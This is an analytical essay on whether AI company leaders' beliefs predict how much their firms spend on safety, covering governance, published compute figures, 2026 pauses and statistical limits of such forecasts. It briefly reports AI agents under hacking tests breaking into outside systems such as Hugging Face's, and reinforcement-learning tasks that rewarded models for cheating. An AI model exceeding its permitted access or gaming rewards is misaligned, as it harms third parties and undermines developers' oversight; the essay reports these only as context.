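In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed the company's CEO, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The directors had the formal power to remove him, but they could not keep him out without risking the loss of most of the company's staff.

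OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its non-profit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints and can remove the company's directors, although it held only about a quarter of the shares at the time. A safety committee at the Foundation can stop the release of a model. However, most of the same people sat on both boards after the change, so the Foundation is probably a weaker outside check on the company than its powers suggest. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, August 2026) described both OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing for expected stock-market listings.

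Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. He now reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's hired CEO, while Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of Alphabet's votes. Although Hassabis is a founder, he has to share Alphabet's computing power with its search engine, cloud business and other operations. A researcher who studied only his beliefs might overlook those of the person who sets his budget.

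On 29 September 2026, all five developers or their parent companies signed a White House agreement on safety, as did the chip maker Nvidia. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, one of the agreement's four commitments is that an independent board committee will receive safety reports from inside and outside the company. That could help bad news reach the directors. But the agreement is voluntary, and a committee that receives reports may not have the power to stop a project.

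### Cash and commitments

A leader whom shareholders can't remove may still have little money to spare. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal, and that much slack should give its leaders more discretion. But it had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, so the payments due within 12 months would alone use up a year's revenue.

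These commitments limit what Anthropic can buy more than how it can use what it buys. The same chips can serve customers, train a more capable model or test whether an existing one is safe. But chips bring in no revenue while they are testing a model, and Anthropic needs revenue from customers to pay for training and testing.

### Four published figures

Safety allocation is the share of staff, computing power or money that a developer devotes to preventing harm from its systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published figures that appear to measure it.

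| Figure | Developer | What it describes | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | OpenAI | A promised share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 | Four years from July 2023 |
| About 20% | OpenAI | The extra computing power needed to monitor models while they run | August 2026 |
| About 6% | Anthropic | Safety work's share of computing power for AI research and development | 13–20 July 2026 |
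| About 150 people | Anthropic | Product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy | From April 2026 |

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research computing power in one week of July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate comes from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers regularly publish how they allocate computing power. The estimate excludes the computing power that serves customers, so safety work's share of the company's total must have been smaller unless Anthropic uses a lot of computing power for safety outside research.

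Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If all of it had gone on research and development, and the July week was typical, safety research would have used about $540 million of computing in those six months. This is a rough upper limit, and the real amount was probably well below it because much of the $8.95 billion went on running Claude for customers. The estimate excludes salaries, which may be a large part of the cost of safety research.

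OpenAI's more recent 20% figure comes from *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and concerns inference, which means running a trained model. For every 100 units of computing power used to run the models OpenAI monitors, monitoring takes roughly another 20. The amount varies a lot between kinds of work, and the post doesn't give the share of computing that OpenAI monitors.

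Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of computing power and uses 600 for research, 340 for customers and 60 for monitoring. Safety projects use 36 of the 600 research units, and the monitoring covers running models that use 300 units. The developer could truthfully report that safety takes 6% of its research computing, that monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the models it covers, or that the two together take 9.6% of all its computing. Someone who compared this developer's 20% with another's 6% could easily conclude that the first cared three times as much about safety, even if the two companies were identical.

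Headcounts have similar problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. His count left out people who worked on more immediate problems, such as preventing ChatGPT from helping criminals. Anthropic's 150 engineers would be about 3% of the roughly 5,300 employees that thezvi found in its filing, but that total dates from September. The company was growing fast, so the engineers were probably a larger share in April. They also did reliability and privacy work, not all of which is safety work in the sense used here.

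Staff numbers also don't show whether people can do their jobs. In October 2026, three researchers who said OpenAI had fired them complained that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026). David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team, had recently resigned.

No equivalent percentages appear to be public for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Their absence is weak evidence about what these companies spend, since a company may withhold a figure that is embarrassingly low or one that would help competitors.

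Charitable pledges are easy to mistake for safety spending because they are so large. Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund and $200 million for research on AI's economic effects, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The fund's shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has suggested that the fund might help workers harmed by AI, which would be valuable but wouldn't make its models less likely to break into computers.

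Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a common standard under which each company would log every job it runs and the computing power used, then publish totals for categories such as research and serving customers. A separate part of the proposal covers how to decide which research counts as improving a model's capabilities. This is hard because a method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks may make it both safer and more useful. They also warn that companies under pressure to slow down could exploit loopholes in the basic method, so they recommend stricter auditing.

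### What became of the 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Later that year, it also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers.

This promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. People often shorten it to "20% of OpenAI's computing power", which would be far more, because OpenAI grew very fast. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and used 2,000 units over the next four years, keeping the promise would take 20 units, or 1% of what it used.

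Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never provided the promised amount. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures to confirm or refute this. The four-year pledge runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still spend the full amount on the same problem. But the pledge is poor evidence of what OpenAI spends now, and outsiders can learn little from a percentage they can't check.

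### The summer of 2026

If a firm's safety allocation depended mainly on fixed qualities of its CEO, it should change little under the same CEO. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their safety allocations sharply while keeping the same CEOs.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company restarted a large training run on 28 August, after setting stricter security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

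OpenAI paused partly because of the break-in and partly because it had found early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model over such concerns. The break-in and the forecast of worse incidents came too close together to separate their effects on OpenAI's decision.

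Anthropic's largest shift came earlier. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the security team began directing a company-wide effort in early April. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic gave three reasons for the effort: its new Mythos model was likely to attract well-resourced attackers, its use of AI agents had outgrown its controls, and it was adding infrastructure quickly.

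At the time, nobody at Anthropic knew that its models had been breaking into outside systems. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. After finding the incidents, it paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of reinforcement learning.

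Anthropic's effort in the spring did not cover the tests that outside companies ran on its models, and the incidents it reported in July took place in those tests. BP's leaders made a similar mistake when they reduced falls and cuts but neglected explosions. Moving 150 engineers was a substantial commitment, but knowing how many people moved wouldn't have revealed that the outside tests were left out.

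Some of the most expensive precautions that year wouldn't appear in a safety budget. In April Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, and it temporarily withdrew more than 10% of them because of faults such as rewarding a model for cheating. OpenAI wrote that its security work had caused "great cost and delays". A company that postpones a training run for two weeks may lose a lot of valuable time without adding anyone to its safety staff.

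A fixed personal trait cannot fully explain these changes, but leaders' beliefs may still have influenced them, because the leaders may have changed their minds about the danger. They may also have worried about lawsuits, regulators or the theft of valuable models. According to Anthropic, its security team directed the effort in April, so the idea may not have come from the CEO.

The two companies' reputations for caution were also a poor guide to how they acted that August. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outstripped its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February. In mid-August it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. OpenAI did announce a pause, which Axios called "a bit of a script flip", though Anthropic had also stopped some of its training.

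Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that when Anthropic listed in November, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". A few weeks earlier, thezvi had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow AI development unless the rest of the industry did too. Both could be true, because a company can delay a model it considers unsafe and still race to build the next one. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had already delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

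## Whether the findings transfer to AI developers, premise by premise

Someone who wants to predict how much an AI developer will spend on safety might reason as follows:

1. In ordinary firms, leaders' beliefs affect how much the firm spends on things it could do without.
2. The heads of leading AI developers have more freedom than most executives.
3. Their beliefs about catastrophic risk should therefore predict their firms' safety allocation.

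The argument also relies on unstated premises, for example that outsiders can find out what the leaders believe and that a leader who worries more will spend more on safety.

The best argument that leaders' beliefs shape safety spending at AI developers is that leaders have little else to base the budget on. A chemical company can look up how often valves fail and copy what other plants do. AI developers have no accident record for the worst hazards and no settled practice to copy, so their leaders have to rely on judgement. Experts' judgements differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, mentions one researcher who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% and another who thinks it is effectively zero. If leaders disagreed even a tenth as much, they should want very different budgets. Founders with special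 voting rights can also act on their opinions more easily than a hired CEO can.

The first premise has less support than it seems to. Most of the research on CEOs' values measured ratings of corporate social responsibility (CSR), and the studies of weather and emissions did not collect CEOs' stated beliefs. Gormsen and colleagues recorded managers' stated beliefs, but only about the cost of capital. None of the studies linked a CEO's belief about a catastrophe to a budget for preventing one.

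### Studies that apply the theory to AI

Researchers have begun to apply upper echelons theory to AI, mostly by studying firms that use AI. Bai and Ringov (2024), in *Human Values Meet Artificial Intelligence*, studied politically neutral S&P 1500 companies between 2010 and 2018. They found that conservative CEOs were less likely than liberal ones to adopt AI, apparently partly because they appointed conservative chief technology officers. The difference was smaller among CEOs with more exposure to information about AI's actual risks.

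Bai and Ringov attribute the result to conservatives' dislike of change and risk. Together with the research on CSR, this suggests that a liberal CEO would care more about people outside the firm but also be keener to press ahead with a new technology. It is therefore hard to say what a CEO's politics implies for safety at an AI developer.

Kikuchi (2025), in *AI Investment and Firm Productivity*, compares 164 Japanese firms that invested in AI with 383 that did not. CEOs of the firms that invested were younger, at 48.3 years old on average compared with 54.1. CEOs with technical degrees were 22.3 percentage points more likely to invest. These results need caution because Kikuchi labels the difference in the share of female CEOs (9.2% and 6.1%) significant at the 1% level, but with that many firms it is only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. Some of the references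 also look doubtful.

Other work is further from the question. Pinski, Hofmann and Benlian (2024) use the theory to ask how executives can foster the development and adoption of AI while averting threats to their own businesses. *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks* (2026) proposes that AI designed around people's needs lowers firm-specific risks, and more so when the CEO has a background in information technology. It also concedes that such a CEO might put automation and efficiency first. IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by dark personalities* applies research on narcissism and similar traits to AI leaders such as Sam Altman, but it is an opinion piece that doesn't test anything.

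None of these studies measures safety spending at a frontier developer, and no published study seems to. The case for applying their findings to AI developers therefore depends on whether its premises hold.

### What leaders say and what they believe

Outsiders mostly know leaders' beliefs from their public statements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation.

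Statements like these might be strategic. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms for their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Describing a product as dangerous may also make it sound powerful.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that some leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he worried that safety would suffer if many organisations raced to build advanced AI. Independent researchers are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at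 least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent.

This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere. His statements from before he ran a company are also a better proxy for his beliefs than recent ones. Chin and colleagues used only donations from before each executive became CEO for the same reason. But a sincere belief can still be convenient, and a leader may choose when to talk about it.

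A more serious weakness of the statements as predictors is that they are too similar. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). If every leader says much the same thing, their statements can't explain why one spends more than another.

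Their statements have differed more over time. In 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to require licences and outside audits for AI. By 2025 he was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). He may have become less worried about the danger, more worried about foreign competitors, or more aware of what a new government wanted to hear. By contrast, thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* found an essay by Amodei entirely consistent with his earlier statements.

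Public speech has some use as a measure. *Measuring CEO responsible leadership* (2026) used computers to score the language of 955 CEOs over 19 years and found that those who scored higher on responsible leadership ran firms with better CSR. But the people who write a CEO's speeches may also write the reports that rating agencies read, so the CEO's language and the firm's CSR rating could improve together without any new spending.

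Scores based on safety policies have a similar problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates developers' policies on "tone from the top", among other things. It gave one developer 25% based on a few sentences, including one that acknowledged catastrophic risks. Public relations staff could have quickly raised that score by changing the wording.

A direct survey would be better if it asked about more than the chance of catastrophe. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticizes Amodei for wanting to begin with transparency laws and add binding rules later, even though he expects very powerful AI within a year or two. He might think politicians won't accept anything stronger yet. To predict what he will do, a researcher would need to know how soon he expects the danger, how much he thinks safety work can reduce it, and how he expects rivals and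 governments to respond.

### How much freedom survives the race

We can infer little from the formal powers of founders and trusts about what rivals, investors and the supply of chips will allow. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, describes how OpenAI originally combined a controlling non-profit, caps on returns to investors and employees, and a duty for managers to put safety before profit. ECGI's *Aligned structuring of AI startups*, a shorter version of the argument, explains that such arrangements should shield managers from pressure to maximise the company's value. But in late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to overhaul its structure. Arrangements that a company can renegotiate when it needs capital give managers limited protection.

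Anthropic has investors to satisfy too. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that Amazon's investment created expectations of a return that will increasingly compete with Anthropic's mission. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power add to that pressure.

The best evidence that some freedom remains comes from November 2026. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to* reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

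In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic described six weeks as "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would cut its lead nearly in half. It would still be ahead after one such delay, but behind after a third. Its leaders seem free to choose among delays of weeks or months, but a leader who thought the world needed a five-year delay could not bring that about alone.

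Beliefs still matter under competition. If a leader expects rivals to slow down as well, she loses less by delaying. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* notes that OpenAI had recently delayed work too. What leaders believe about each other could therefore matter as much as what they believe about AI. Two leaders who both want to slow down may continue at full speed because each doubts that the other will slow down.

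### Safety work that also pays

The CSR studies are relevant mainly if safety work resembles charity, which costs money and benefits other people. Some of it does, but some also serves customers, who want AI systems that follow instructions and don't leak their data. Good security protects the public from misuse of a stolen model and also protects the company's most valuable property. A leader who thinks catastrophic risk is nonsense would still pay for a lot of this work.

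Suppose every developer's leader buys 60 units of safety work because it helps the product. An unworried leader buys another 20 units purely as a precaution, and a worried one buys another 60. The worried leader spends three times as much on pure precaution but only 1.5 times as much on safety overall (120 units compared with 80). A researcher who had only the totals would underestimate how much the leader's belief affected spending on pure precaution.

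Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that even costly precautions can benefit the company that takes them. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies became much more interested in those practices. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers. If he is right, a sceptical rival might copy a precaution to hire good engineers, and differences in belief would produce smaller differences in spending. No independent test of this claim seems to exist.

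Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but one day's rise isn't enough to show that investors thought caution was good for business. The Business Times describes the rise as a rebound after a fall the week before, and reports of a forthcoming announcement about encryption came out on the same day.

Large companies' responses to AI risks also fit the idea that self-interest matters. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares the risks that the world's largest companies respond to with experts' views on how responsible AI developers are for each risk. Among the AI developers in the top 100, 49% responded to discrimination and 26% to problems with capability and robustness, meaning systems that fail or behave unreliably. The experts rated developers as more responsible for capability and robustness problems (4.8) than for discrimination (4.1). Companies may pay more attention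 to discrimination because they can already be sued for it.

These objections weaken predictions about total safety spending more than predictions about precautions that no customer would pay for and no rival would copy, such as delaying a model that is ready to sell. A leader's beliefs should show most clearly in those precautions. To detect the effect, researchers would have to separate them from other safety work, and none of the published allocation figures does this.

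### Danger as a reason to build

Fear of accidents can give the CEO of an AI developer a reason to build faster, whereas a chemical plant's CEO who learns that leaks are more likely has a reason to buy valves but no new reason to make chemicals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI would give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. He says that Anthropic tries to take a middle way and to get companies to compete on safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* attributes Musk's participation to a belief that others would build superintelligence without him. According to TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, even people who consider AI an existential risk often fear that an American slowdown would let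 China pull ahead.

Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if they stay out of AI. The first expects her company to set a good example and reduce the chance by a quarter, to 15%. The second expects his company to speed up the race and raise the chance to 25%. She starts a company and he doesn't, although they agree about how dangerous AI is. If she then decides that the original chance is 40%, she will expect her company to reduce it to 30%. That is a reduction of 10 percentage points instead of 5, so she expects to do more good by building AI than she did when she thought it was less dangerous.

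This example also shows why the heads of AI developers are an unusual group. Many people who fear AI have concluded that they shouldn't build it, so they don't run AI companies. The leaders who fear it most are often confident that their own company will make things better. That confidence may be justified, or it may be the overconfidence that leads CEOs to overrate their own projects. A forecast based on how worried leaders are would not account for that confidence.

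A leader's fear that a reckless rival will win could raise or lower a company's safety allocation. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 10 for safety. Its leader becomes more afraid of such a rival, so she raises money, expands to 300 units and devotes 24 to safety. The computing power used for safety has more than doubled, but its share has fallen from 10% to 8%. Someone who measured only the share would conclude that she had become less worried.

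A defender of the transfer argument could reply that fear seems to have made Amodei more cautious once he thought the danger was close. In September 2026 he wrote that he had become convinced he should slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two months later his company delayed its next model. On this view, someone who expects AI to be dangerous in ten years has a reason to build a careful company now, but has a reason to hold back once he expects the danger within months.

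This fits the events, but the events are also compatible with building quickly. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A company can take more precautions every year while the danger grows even faster.

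### Whether it is the employees' beliefs that count

AI researchers are hard to replace, and their opinions may matter as much as the CEO's. Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick's study of employees' politics suggests this, as does the role OpenAI's staff played in bringing Altman back in 2023.

However, employees who disagree with their leader often leave instead of changing the company. Alexander lists several who left OpenAI or Anthropic and later warned about AI, including Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) reports that nine of OpenAI's eleven founders had stepped down or gone on long leave. In the online discussion *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, one participant argues that a company can also deter people with strong views on safety from applying.

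Departures and hiring both tend to make a company's staff resemble its leader. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its responsible practices. If so, his beliefs would affect the company partly through theirs, and theirs would not be a rival explanation. But employees could also influence their leader, since a leader who needs his researchers to stay may adopt their concerns.

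There are too few AI developers for statistics to settle whether leaders' or employees' beliefs affect spending. If the two groups' beliefs had a correlation of 0.8 across firms, the standard error of each one's estimated effect would be 1/√(1 − 0.8²), or about 1.7, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Someone who only wants a forecast can use whichever group's beliefs are easier to measure, but someone who wants to change what the company does has to decide whether to persuade the CEO or the staff.

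### Founders who are still in charge

Founders or co-founders run all the leading AI developers. The main estimates of the CEO effect leave out founders who never handed over the job, so they provide almost no direct evidence about Zuckerberg, Amodei or Altman.

Adams and colleagues' work on powerful CEOs and the Stanford studies of young firms give some reason to expect a founder to have more influence, but both had to compare one founder's firm with other people's firms. Meta, for example, may differ from Anthropic because of its founder or because it sells advertising.

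Researchers could also study a founder who changes her mind, since the firm and the person stay the same. They could record her beliefs at regular intervals and check whether the safety allocation follows. Amodei's essay in September and the delay in November follow the expected order. But The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern had also made safety laws more likely that autumn. A leader whose beliefs had not changed might have delayed a model to show lawmakers that his company could be trusted.

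The test would be stronger if a leader's belief and outside pressure moved in opposite directions. Suppose a founder privately became more worried in a year when public interest faded, no accidents happened and investors wanted faster growth. If her company's safety allocation rose anyway, her belief would be the most likely reason.

### How accurate a forecast could be

Even if every premise held, a forecast based on leaders would often be wrong. Suppose that safety allocations follow a bell curve across firms, that leaders' contributions do too, and that these contributions are unrelated to everything else that affects the allocation. If leaders explain a share $R^2$ of the variation, the correlation between a leader's contribution and the firm's allocation is $r = \sqrt{R^2}$. Someone who knew the leaders' contributions perfectly, and nothing else, would correctly pick which of two randomly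 chosen firms has the higher allocation with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where the arcsine is in radians. Guessing at random gives 50%. The number of firms a researcher would need for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% level is roughly

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2$$

The table applies both formulas to three estimates for CSR ratings, since nobody has any for safety allocation.

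| Estimate | Share of variation | Correlation | Correct ordering of two firms | Firms needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest CEO effect | 30% | 0.55 | 68% | 24 |
| Lowest CEO effect | 6.8% | 0.26 | 58% | 113 |
| CEO's political donations | 0.25% | 0.05 | 52% | About 3,100 |

The 68% figure applies to a forecaster who knows everything about how the leader affects the firm, including the leader's values, skill and appetite for risk. If the leader's belief about catastrophe accounted for a quarter of that contribution, a forecaster who knew only the belief would get the order right about 59% of the time. If the forecaster had only public statements that correlated at 0.5 with the real belief, the figure would be about 54%.

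Forecasts would be more accurate for leaders who differ a lot. If two leaders' contributions were two standard deviations apart and leaders explained 30% of the variation, the forecaster would be right about 82% of the time. This is the best counterargument to the low figures, because many people care most about the contrast between a very cautious leader and a reckless one. The argument is weaker when most of the leaders say similar things. The calculation also assumes a bell curve for convenience, although a decision to delay a model is closer to yes or no.

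The forecast is even harder to test. With six developers, one more than the previous section compared, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Belief would have to explain about 66% of the variation, more than twice the highest estimate of the share explained by everything about a CEO. If the true correlation were 0.55, a study of six developers would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published allocation figures so far, and with two firms the correlation is always 1 or −1, unless they are tied on either measure.

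A correlation found across six developers this year may not help forecast next year, even if those six are nearly the whole industry. One developer may have had a high safety allocation this year because of a break-in or a delayed shipment of chips, and with six firms, one such event can create or hide a correlation.

A forecaster would probably do better to start from what the firm did before. In the study by Wernicke and colleagues that produced the 30% figure, the firm's condition before the CEO took over explained 33.8% of the variation in CSR scores. By the same formula, a forecaster who knew only that condition would rank two firms correctly about 70% of the time, and one who also had perfect knowledge of the CEO would do so about 79% of the time. The gain would probably be smaller for a founder, because her firm's past spending already reflects her beliefs. Knowing her beliefs would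 improve the forecast most just after she had changed her mind.
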